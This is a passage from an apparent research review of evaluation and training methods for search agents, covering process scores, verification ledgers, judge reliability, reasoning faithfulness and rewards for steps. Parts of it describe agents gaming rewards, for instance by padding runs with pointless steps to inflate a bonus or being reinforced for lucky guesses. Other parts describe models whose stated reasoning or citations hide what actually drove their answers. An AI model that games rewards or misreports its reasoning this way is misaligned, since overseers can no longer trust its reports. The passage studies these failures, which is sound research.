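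| Test set | Path shape only | With constraint grounding | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| WebWalker-Hard, parallel | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

Where an agent uses a requirement matters. On BrowseComp, constraint grounding alone had an AUC of 0.764. Giving credit for requirements used anywhere in the run, including in abandoned searches, lowered the AUC to 0.459, no better than chance.

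Prior-knowledge reliance is a weaker signal. On the parallel DeepSearchQA questions, its AUC by itself was 0.305, so correct runs tended to show more unsourced content than wrong ones. One possible reason is that a run with no supporting searches has no queries in which to count such content. The DeepSearchQA figures are also imprecise, because each question type has only 25 questions and the weakest agent answered only three of the parallel ones correctly.

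Some of the association reflects how much the agents searched. A model that used only the number of queries and pages visited, the length of the log and the share of repeated queries reached an AUC of 0.775 on BrowseComp, fairly close to the graph's 0.855. On DeepSearchQA, it did little better than chance.

The group also compared the graph score with GPT-5.2 acting as a judge of whether each answer was correct. The judge saw either the full log or just the question, the answer and the list of queries:

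| Method | Verdicts that were right | Correct runs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Graph score | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Judge with the full log | 73.8% | 47.5% |
| Judge with the query list | 67.7% | 30.4% |

The graph score had an advantage. The group chose the score's cut-off separately for each agent and test set, using other questions whose outcomes they knew. The judge was not calibrated this way and was told not to use its own knowledge. It was stricter than the graph score, and the answers it called correct were more often correct (83.7% compared with 73.0%). Calibrating the judge's confidence in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

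### When the graph and the answer disagree

A process measure needs a purpose beyond predicting correctness, because an evaluator who has the reference answers can check correctness directly. A good process measure should also sometimes disagree with the outcome. When an agent guesses "Vienna" from a concert programme, the answer is right but the process score should be low, and every such case reduces the AUC. A measure could also achieve a high AUC by detecting easy questions, which tend to produce tidy searches and correct answers. Comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same question would remove that effect.

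Sang and colleagues therefore audited 100 cases where the graph score didn't match the answer's correctness. In 68, the answer was wrong but the score was high, and in the other 32, the answer was right but the score was low.

| Agent | Accuracy | Wrong, high score | Right, low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 28.9% | 18 | 3 |
| MiroThinker | 50.0% | 3 | 10 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57.4% | 4 | 9 |
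| Tongyi framework with GPT-5 | 58.1% | 11 | 9 |
| Tongyi framework with Qwen3-32B | 17.8% | 32 | 1 |

The 68–32 split mostly reflects the two weakest agents. The group selected cases separately for each agent, and when an agent is wrong 82% of the time, even its best-scoring runs include many wrong answers. Among the other three agents, poorly structured correct answers outnumber well-structured wrong ones 28 to 18. The 100 cases are also only a sample. The precision and recall in the judge comparison imply about 300 disagreements, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

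The well-structured wrong answers show that constraint grounding measures whether an agent searched for a requirement, but not whether the results satisfied it. In one BrowseComp run, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them even after finding some that contradicted the question. The run still scored well because the queries that led to its answer used the question's requirements.

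Most of the poorly structured correct answers came from excessive searching, and a smaller group relied on unsourced knowledge that happened to be right. In one WebWalker run, Tongyi DeepResearch reached the answer through a series of nearly identical queries, which spread the support over many edges and lowered the score. The agent wasted effort, but its answer should be judged differently from an unsourced one because a reader could still check it.

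The audit itself is limited because a language model assigned the causes, and for each kind of disagreement it could only choose between two explanations or say it was uncertain. Neither pair of explanations included an error in the graph or in the reference answer.

### Stopping with conditions unchecked

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a ledger for each candidate answer to track whether search results satisfy the question's conditions. For each condition, an evaluator model records whether the retrieved text satisfies it, refutes it or leaves it unknown, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. A final answer is *underverified* if the retrieved text doesn't show that the answer meets every condition, even if it's correct.

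In the parallel opera example, the agent's answer of "Ilse Marten" would be underverified because no page mentioned teaching in Graz. The ledger separates four ways in which this can happen, and several can occur in one run:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent states that Marten taught in Graz without finding any evidence.
- **Overlooked refutation:** a page says that Marten never taught, and the agent doesn't reject the candidate. The Silk Sonic run appears to be a case of this.
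- **Stagnation:** the last three steps change nothing in the ledger while a condition remains unknown.
- **Premature exit:** the agent answers without ever addressing Graz.

Ko and colleagues tested agents on 215 questions from five test sets, each with at least three independent conditions. The last two rows of the table add a check to the gpt-oss-120b agent:

| Agent | Accuracy | Underverified answers |
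|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reminded to check | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown a live ledger | 50.7% | 49.8% |

Tongyi DeepResearch gave correct but underverified answers 19.1% of the time, which is about a third of its correct answers. Some of the missed checks may be harmless, such as the shipbuilding detail in the Kaiser Ventures question, but the ledger treats all conditions as equally necessary.

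The reminder told the agent to check all the conditions whenever it tried to answer, up to three times. This mostly led it to verify answers that were already correct. The live ledger, which listed the evidence for each candidate after every step, also helped it find better candidates. One question asked which rabbi had worked for two particular congregations, one in Philadelphia and one in Connecticut. An agent without the ledger chose a rabbi who had led the Connecticut congregation but whose link to the Philadelphia one was a wedding. An agent with the ledger found Abraham Feldman, who had served both.

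Underverified answers may have fallen partly because the same model maintained the live ledger and graded the runs. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 judged the final answers. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the ledger raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, or about five questions.

In a small check of 30 runs, a majority of human annotators supported the evaluator's verdicts on every run. Each run had fewer than six tool calls, so the check provides little evidence about the evaluator's reliability on long runs.

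The agent with the live ledger gave 37 answers that were fully verified but counted as wrong. A review that relied on ChatGPT with web search found that 24 were valid answers missing from the reference, six contained reasoning errors, five relied on outdated or unreliable sources, and two had evidence that the evaluator had misread. Accepting the 24 valid answers would raise the agent's accuracy from 50.7% to about 62%, although other agents' scores might rise as well.

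### Finding the hop where an agent fails

Hop-level labels help locate a failure in a chain of facts. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) pairs each of its 1,305 questions with the shorter questions a language model used to build it. An evaluator can therefore ask the two-hop and three-hop versions of a four-hop question to see how far an agent gets. The team dropped questions that a model could answer from memory or with one supporting document missing, and three people reviewed each remaining question.

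GPT-5's exact-match score on sequential questions fell from 48.4% with two hops to 33.3% with three and 22.6% with four. The table covers the four-hop questions. "Depth reached" is the average length of the longest version that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Exact match | Depth reached | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 2.40 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| o4-mini | 21.4% | 2.11 | 4.72 | 7.78 |
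| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 1.02 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.0% | 0.83 | 4.13 | 2.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8% | 0.93 | 4.17 | 2.76 |

Correct runs took about four steps, one per hop. In failed runs, GPT-5 and o4-mini searched for much longer, while Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop early. The figures for correct runs by the three weaker models are rough, because each answered only a few of the 84 questions correctly.

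The depth measure depends on separate runs. An agent may answer the two-hop version correctly and then search differently on the four-hop version, so the labels are more direct evidence of the agent's ability than of how it searched in a given run.

The automatically combined questions can also be hard to read. One asks for the trading area around the home city of a football team that faced a player who kicked a particular field goal, and it puts the phrase "in his sixth career game-winner" at the end of the clause about the kick. The phrase is meant to identify the opposing team, but the model used it to identify the player. You and colleagues call this a planning failure, though a careful human reader could easily make the same mistake.

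### Putting accuracy and process into one score

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the answer and the process in a single number. They argue that accuracy creates a "high-score illusion" by giving full marks to correct answers that agents reach through wasteful or unsound work. Their *utility* for a run is

U = A × √(E × C),

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is efficiency and C is cognitive quality. With the paper's settings,

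E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K) and C = (G + R) / 2.

T is the number of steps, and K is their total cost, with a penalty for consecutive steps that bring no new information. G measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims in the answer. R falls from 1 towards 0 the longer an agent takes to recover from misleading information planted in the task.

Multiplying E by C is meant to stop strength in one from hiding weakness in the other. But C is an ordinary average, so a good R can hide a G of zero. Take three of the opera runs that ended in the correct answer "Vienna". Suppose that each search costs 1, that there is no repetition penalty, and that R is 1 because the agent met no misleading information:

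| Run | Searches | E | G | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound retrieval | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Needless searches | 16 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Lucky guess | 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The unsupported guess scores the same as a fully supported answer with fourteen extra searches.

The measure of new information also works poorly for multi-hop questions. It compares each search result with the reference answer, so the encyclopedia entry naming Marten may seem to add nothing if it doesn't resemble "Vienna", even though the agent needs it.

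Among the open agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy on the 500 main tasks (65.8%) but a utility of only 0.65, while AgentFounder had the highest utility (0.81) and an accuracy of 60.1%. Chen and colleagues present this reversal as evidence of the illusion.

Those utilities don't match the formula. Every wrong answer scores 0, so an agent that is right 60.1% of the time could hardly average 0.81. Averaging over only the correct answers doesn't give the published utilities either. With the published values of E and C, that average would be about 0.89 for AgentFounder and 0.76 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Multiplying these averages by each agent's accuracy gives roughly 0.54 and 0.50. AgentFounder would then lead DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.04 instead of 0.16, and would tie with a third agent, WebSailor-V2.

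## How far can step-level scores be trusted?

Step-level scores are fairly reliable when a judge answers a narrow question about one step, but much less reliable when it has to find a mistake somewhere in a long run. SeekBench's judges agreed fairly well with experts when they assigned fixed labels, but SearchAtlas's graph score beat a judge that read the full log. Even an accurate verdict on a step may not show how the agent reached its answer, and a method that expects one route can penalise a good alternative.

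### Planting faults to test the judges

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) measures what judges miss by giving them runs with known faults. It starts with a run by a strong research agent and checks that the place to be altered doesn't already contain the chosen fault. A language model then adds the fault by rewriting one step, or one passage of the final report, and leaves the rest unchanged. Two annotators check each result. The benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs of original and altered versions.

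The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds if it gives the original a higher score. The table shows the best result that any of 14 judges achieved on each kind of fault:

| Where | Planted fault | Pairs | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Shallow reflection on results | 40 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | Repeated searches that make no progress | 29 | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Evidence left out or made up | 71 | 38.0% |
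| Tool use | Wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Wrong or missing search terms, irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Claims that the sources don't support | 54 | 51.9% |
| Report | Incomplete or off-topic content | 58 | 43.1% |
| Report | Missing, false or badly cited evidence | 83 | 51.8% |
| Report | Poor wording | 30 | 50.0% |
| Report | Incoherence | 29 | 65.5% |

No judge was best at everything. The highest overall scores were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports.

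These figures only approximate detection rates, because a tie counts as a miss. Judges give whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, so they may detect a small fault in a long run without changing any rating. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the reasoning faults, probably because it gave equal scores to nearly every pair. Chance can also raise a judge's score. A judge that tied on 20% of pairs and chose at random on the rest would score 40% without detecting anything.

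Judges did better when they saw only the altered step and the steps before it than when they saw the whole run. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. An evaluator who doesn't know where the fault is would have to repeat this for every step. Some faults, such as shallow reflection, were easier to catch in the whole run.

Judging steps separately can also make a judge too lenient. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, one judge looked at each screenshot alone and passed a criterion if any screenshot showed evidence for it. It wrongly passed 188 criteria, compared with 79 for a judge that saw the whole run.

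### Finding the errors that agents really make

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unaltered runs. Half the runs came from HotpotQA and GAIA, and half from other tasks that require tools. People labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps were reasonable but made little progress, such as a search that found nothing useful.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the labels. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or correctly reported that there was none. The judges were biased towards labelling steps "correct" and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Based on the published step counts, a judge that labelled every step "correct" would match roughly 63% of the labels, and eight of the 20 judges did worse.

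People don't fully agree on these labels either. The original annotators, who could see suggestions from three language models, agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. A separate group that labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions matched 84.1% of the original labels, only slightly more than the best judge did.

Longer research runs are harder. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs on GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp and divided each into *spans*, stretches of work with a single goal. Experts marked a span as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer. The experts found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

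The group then selected 1,000 runs with errors to make a benchmark, TELBench. They asked four models to find the faulty spans, first with a plain prompt and then with DRIFT, a method that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each and traces which later spans depend on it:

| Judge | Error-span F1, plain prompt | Error-span F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
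|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |

DRIFT looks for much the same kind of error that the experts marked, so part of its advantage may come from a clearer definition of an error. Even with DRIFT, the judges missed the first error in about three-quarters of the runs. The first-error scores are lower than those in AgentProcessBench partly because every TELBench run contains an error, so a judge gets no credit for recognising an error-free run.

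Newer judges with more specific instructions can do much better. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether agents had met written criteria, some about the process, and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either did with people. The tasks tested whether agents followed skill specifications, so the result may not carry over to web research. Still, it is a reason to ask a judge specific questions, such as "Does this page give Marten's birthplace?", instead of having it rate a whole run for accuracy.

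### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A judge can read every step correctly and still learn little about how the agent reached its answer if the written reasoning didn't affect the answer. Researchers test whether it did by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

Changing the prompt can test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer. Suppose a model answers "Vienna" to the opera question, and the evaluator asks again with a note that a professor thinks the answer is Graz. If the model switches to "Graz", honest reasoning should mention the note. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 open models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage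 points apart. A search agent may likewise rely on a remembered answer without mentioning it.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions the model had answered correctly, inserted a mistake into one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on easy maths problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks.

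Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But a model that relies on a step when it is correct might still recover when the step is wrong. They tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the share of recoveries labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the judge's instructions.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a whole argument for a different answer. They called a model's reasoning faithful only if it met two conditions:

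- The reasoning and answer were consistent with each other both before and after the change, or the model explained any switch.
- The inserted argument changed the model's later reasoning or its answer.

By this test, 49.7% of outputs from 12 open models were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. The second condition, as written, also fails a model that identifies the flaw in the inserted argument and keeps its original answer, which is hardly a fault. Once the group accounted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness.

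The experiment closest to multi-hop search had more encouraging results. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested whether changing a small model's internal state at one step changes its final answer. The models followed chains of two to six invented facts. To illustrate, a model might write "Step 1: Marten", naming a composer, before answering "Vienna", the composer's birthplace. The researchers also ran a version in which step 1 led to a different composer, and recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote that name. They then copied this activity into the original run at the point where the model wrote "Marten", and checked whether the answer changed to the other composer's birthplace.

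With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when the activity was copied to a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt had the predicted effect only 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the facts. Editing the text of a step raised the rate to 88.2%, which suggests that text-editing tests overstate how much the model relied on its steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68% on two-hop chains to 30% on six-hop chains.

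Written reasoning therefore affects a model's answer, at least when the model has to work out that answer from supplied facts. The facts here were invented, so neither model could have remembered the answer, but a search agent that already knows Marten's birthplace might depend much less on its written steps.

### What this means for support checks

Support checks can't show whether a claim came from the page that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *post-rationalized* if the model drew the answer from its training and then found a document that matched.

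*Cited but Unused* (2026) detects such citations by editing the source. In the opera example, the evaluator would replace "Vienna" with "Graz" throughout the retrieved biography and have the model answer again. If it answers "Graz", it used the biography. If it still answers "Vienna", the evaluator concludes that the claim came from memory. But the test only shows whether the model follows the biography or its memory when the two conflict. In the original run they agreed, so either alone might have been enough to produce the answer.

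Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. A reader can still use such a citation to verify the answer, but it makes the model look less dependent on memory than it is.

Conversely, a document can influence a run without supporting the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes which documents a search agent receives and replays the run. How useful a document looked by itself barely predicted its effect on the outcome. For example, the encyclopedia entry on *The Salt Road* gives no birthplace, but without the entry the agent might never search for Marten.

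### When there is more than one good route

Counting hops can wrongly register a skipped step when the agent takes a sound shorter route, such as using a single article that covers both hops of the opera question. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluators for relying mainly on a single reference route, which penalises legitimate strategies. SeekBench and SearchAtlas avoid this problem because they compare steps with what the agent retrieved.

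Researchers working on other kinds of agent have tried several remedies:

- **Combine several successful runs.** *AgentLens* (2026) merges at least two successful runs by coding agents into a graph of acceptable routes. It never includes the run being scored in its own reference. A good route that no earlier agent took will still be missing.
- **Compare only the number of actions.** *DetourBench* (2026) calculates the fewest actions that could solve each task and compares every successful run with that minimum. Five models all solved eight of its 25 tasks on every attempt, but at different costs. On the open web, nobody can calculate the minimum, and a lucky first query might beat any sensible plan.
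- **Look for defects.** *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tells its judge to mark an error only for a real flaw, such as a step that needs information the agent doesn't have. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 92.6% of 54 valid plans that differed from the reference, about the same as its 92.2% agreement across all plans.

The third approach suits search agents best because it doesn't require a list of every good route. But it depends on the judge detecting real flaws, which judges often miss in long research runs.

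### The cost of checking steps, and GroundEval's fixed rules

Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours labelling the runs for Wang and colleagues. Automatic checks are cheaper, but at SearchAtlas's $1.88 per run, building graphs for all 1,266 BrowseComp questions would still cost about $2,400 for each agent tested.

Systems also record their runs differently. Wang and colleagues used two agent frameworks, one that logged events in order and one that nested the work of sub-agents inside a manager's log. They had to convert both kinds of log into a common format before comparing them. With commercial products, an evaluator may not be able to see or edit the reasoning.

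*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores the documents an agent searched, opened and cited against a *contract*, a list of what the agent must check and what it may use. The scoring doesn't use the agent's reasoning text or a judge. Software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. The agent can work in any order, and the same record always gets the same score.

The system is designed for agents that answer questions from a company's records, and tests three things:

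- whether an agent looked in the right places before saying that something didn't happen
- whether it used only information that a particular employee could have seen at the time
- whether it identified a cause that the records support

The score for a run is

S = (wₐA + wₜT) × (1 − v)²,

where A is the answer score, T is the score for the agent's actions, wₐ and wₜ are their weights, and v is the rate at which the agent broke access or time limits. Breaking the rules half the time cuts the score to a quarter.

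In Flynt's main example, an agent reported that a page had never been created. The page existed, but the agent hadn't opened it. With A = 0, T = 0.273, v = 0 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the run scored 0.191. Two language models rated the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

Those judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, with no record of its searches and no reference answer. The example shows that plausible writing can mislead a judge that has nothing to check it against, but it doesn't show that fixed rules work better than a judge with the full record. The agent's final answer was also wrong, so scoring that answer alone would have caught the failure.

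Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about an invented company. When the model had access to the company's records instead of answering from the question alone, its answer score fell from 0.487 to 0.359 on questions about absence and from 0.220 to 0.063 on questions about causes. These results leave open whether the questions are a good test of finding evidence.

GroundEval also has important limits. It can confirm that an agent opened Marten's biography, but not that the agent understood or needed it. It can't detect evidence that reached the model outside a recorded tool call. Each agent framework needs its own adapter to record a run, so the problem of log formats remains. On the open web, it would also be hard to list in advance every page that could support an answer.

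### When is the final answer enough?

An outcome score avoids most of these difficulties. It takes little computation, since a program or a short call to a judge can compare an answer with a reference. It works for any system that gives an answer, including commercial products with hidden reasoning. It doesn't penalise an agent for finding a shortcut or writing few notes, and a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong date count as correct.

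Step scores can also favour weaker agents. In *AgentProcessBench*, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

Accuracy is enough for ranking agents if the answers are too recent to be in the models' training data, hard to guess and easy to check. Under those conditions, an agent that scores higher is probably better at finding answers, even if some of its successful runs contain errors. The test must also be large enough. If one agent is right 60% of the time and another 65%, the test needs about 720 questions for that gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Comparing the agents question by question can reduce that number.

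Accuracy is less useful for finding out what to fix. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that carry out transactions, points out that checking the final state of a database avoids a judge's mistakes but can't show where the agent went wrong.

Final-answer accuracy is also not enough when nobody can check the answer. Someone who asks an agent to review the evidence on a new treatment, or to confirm that no company has tried an idea, has no reference answer to compare the result with. The agent's accuracy on other questions gives some idea of how far to trust it, but the user needs to know where it looked and whether its sources support what it wrote. Judges are still unreliable at checking this, so a person needs to check the sources for any claim that matters.

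Step scores can also help choose among several attempts at the same question when there is no reference answer. Fan and colleagues had five models each choose from eight attempts at GAIA questions. All five did better when they chose by predicted success and then by step quality than when they used predicted success alone. The best result rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. However, the published percentages imply a test of only 53 questions, so that gain is four more correct answers.

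## Does rewarding only the final answer teach poor search habits?

Rewarding only the final answer can teach an agent to search too much, because a search sometimes helps and is never penalized. The evidence that it teaches other bad habits is weaker. In experiments with small models, extra rewards for good steps often raised accuracy by a few points, but badly designed ones lowered it. Few of the research groups confirmed that habits had improved using a measure separate from the reward.

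### How one reward spreads over a whole run

A flaw in a scoring rule does more damage when the score is used as a training reward. Marking a lucky guess as correct makes an evaluation result misleading, and rewarding that guess during training also makes the agent more likely to guess again.

A common training method called GRPO has the agent attempt each question several times and compares the attempts:

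advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Outcome Reward*), so training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent attempts the opera question five times. Three attempts answer "Vienna" and earn a reward of 1, one through sound retrieval, one through a lucky guess and one after fourteen needless searches. The other two find Ilse Marten's name with a sensible query but answer "Graz" and earn 0. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. Training therefore reinforces the fourteen needless queries as strongly as the two useful ones, and discourages the sensible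 query in the wrong attempts.

Some of these errors cancel out over many questions. A query that doesn't affect the answer should appear in right and wrong attempts alike, so training has little effect on how often the agent makes it. But nothing discourages the query, and whenever an extra search happens to help, training reinforces a general habit of searching once more.

Researchers first compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers to school maths problems as supervising the steps, but more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained on human labels for each step was better at picking out correct solutions to harder problems than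 one trained on final answers.

### What agents do after training on answers alone

Wang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with an exact-match reward, then checked their runs on seven test sets for three faults: answering without searching, repeating a query, and sending an invalid query, such as a blank one. The smaller model had at least one fault in 23.4% of its runs. The published recall figures imply that the larger model did in about 11%.

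In the smaller agent's faulty runs, the retrieved text contained the answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% in its other runs. Part of that gap is automatic, because runs without a search count as faulty and retrieve nothing. Hard questions may also cause both repeated queries and poor results. The reported gap in exact match is wider, at 19.8% against 52.0%. However, those figures imply an overall score of about 44.5%, while the agent scored 36.0%.

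Counting faults after training can't show that the training caused them, since the model may have had them beforehand. The group's remedy, DeSA, suggests that an outcome reward can even reduce them. Its first stage rewards a run if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and its second rewards only an exact match.

| 3-billion-parameter agent | Runs with a fault | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
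|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Faulty runs fell by half during the second stage, when training rewarded only the agent's final answers. The habits an agent has before outcome-only training therefore seem to matter a good deal.

At 7 billion parameters, DeSA averaged 41.8% exact match across the test sets, compared with 39.6% for its outcome-only Search-R1 baseline. But the best outcome-only version of Search-R1 averaged 43.1% with a different starting model and training algorithm, so those choices can matter as much as the reward.

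*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause because it tracked an agent's searching during outcome-only training. Runs without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. The share of questions the model could answer without searching also grew, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The agent was therefore searching more even though it needed to search less, although some of the later searches may have been useful checks.

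Skipped searches are a fault in one of these studies and almost disappear in the other. One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues count every skipped search as a fault, even when the model knows the answer. The training runs also differ. When Tang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, it searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory and skipped the search on the rest.

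### Rewarding each good decision to search or not

HiPRAG adds a bonus for the share of steps that are neither over-searches nor under-searches, as judged by the detectors described earlier. Wu and colleagues define the reward as

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps),

where A is 1 if the answer is correct and F is 1 if the output follows the required format. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, however good its steps.

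Two different runs can correctly answer the question about the river in the composer's birthplace. The first is the six-step run from earlier, in which HiPRAG's detectors found one over-search and one under-search. The second searches for the composer, then for the birthplace, and correctly recalls the river.

| Run | Good steps | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
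| Six steps, two faults | 4 of 6 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 × 4/6 = 1.27 |
| Three steps, no faults | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 × 3/3 = 1.40 |

The bonus distinguishes between runs that would earn the same outcome reward. But it depends on the proportion of good steps, so an agent can raise it by adding pointless steps that count as good. If the first run added four true but pointless remarks from memory, such as "Vienna is in Austria", it would have eight good steps out of ten and earn 1.32. Repeating a necessary search also counts as a good step.

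In the like-for-like comparison given earlier, the bonus cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's over-search rate from 5.2% to 2.3% and raised its accuracy, measured by cover exact match, from 61.2% to 67.2%. The bonus raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points.

Most of the gain seems to come from discouraging wrong memories, as a breakdown for one 3-billion-parameter model shows:

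| Bonus depends on | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Targeting over-search alone lowered accuracy slightly, and the agent relied more on wrong memories. The two agents' published over-search rates are identical on all seven test sets, so one of the two 4.9% figures is probably a copying error.

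The same detectors supplied the training reward and the final over-search and under-search rates, so those rates are not independent evidence of better habits. The accuracy gain is more convincing because measuring it doesn't involve the detectors. Accuracy also stayed between 63.4% and 64.1% when Qwen models replaced the GPT judges during training.

Tang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, provide an outside test. It supports the accuracy gain but not the saving in searches:

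| 3-billion-parameter agents | Searches per question, HiPRAG paper | Searches per question, SAAS paper | Accuracy, SAAS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.45 | 1.47 | 41.2% |
| HiPRAG | 1.75 | 1.89 | 43.6% |

HiPRAG searched 29% less than Search-R1 in one paper and 29% more in the other. The papers' search counts differ mostly for Search-R1, so the groups may have tested different trained versions of it. In the outside test at 7 billion parameters, HiPRAG was again more accurate, 49.8% to 42.9%, but it made 2.19 searches per question, compared with 1.25 for Search-R1.

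The larger HiPRAG agent also searched on every question that the model could answer from memory. That is hard to reconcile with an over-search rate of 2.3%, even though one figure counts questions and the other counts searches. HiPRAG's detector asks the trained agent itself to answer each query from memory. If training made the agent worse at answering from memory, its over-search rate would fall even if its searching did not improve.

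### Rewarding reasoning that uses the documents

Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Search-R1, called VERITAS-R1, with small extra rewards for two of their three faithfulness links. The reward is 1 for an exact match, up to 0.05 for reasoning that uses the search results properly, and 0.02 for a final thought that contains the answer. The best version left out the 0.02 reward. Its average exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and its information-to-thought score rose from 0.608 to 0.697. Three further training runs scored 44.2% to 44.6%, so the accuracy gain is small but fairly stable.

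The same model supplied the information-to-thought reward and produced those before-and-after scores. The thought-to-answer score is a better check because this version's reward did not include it. That score rose from 0.808 to 0.869 on average, although it fell on three of the seven test sets.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers, but their results on individual test sets don't fit that explanation well:

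| Test set | Change in information-to-thought score | Change in exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +0.171 | +0.4 points |
| PopQA | +0.124 | +1.3 points |
| Bamboogle | +0.093 | +3.1 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +0.005 | +4.2 points |

Accuracy rose most where the faithfulness score hardly changed. The extra reward may have helped in some other way, for example by changing how widely the agent explored during training.

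### Learning from attempts that all get the same reward

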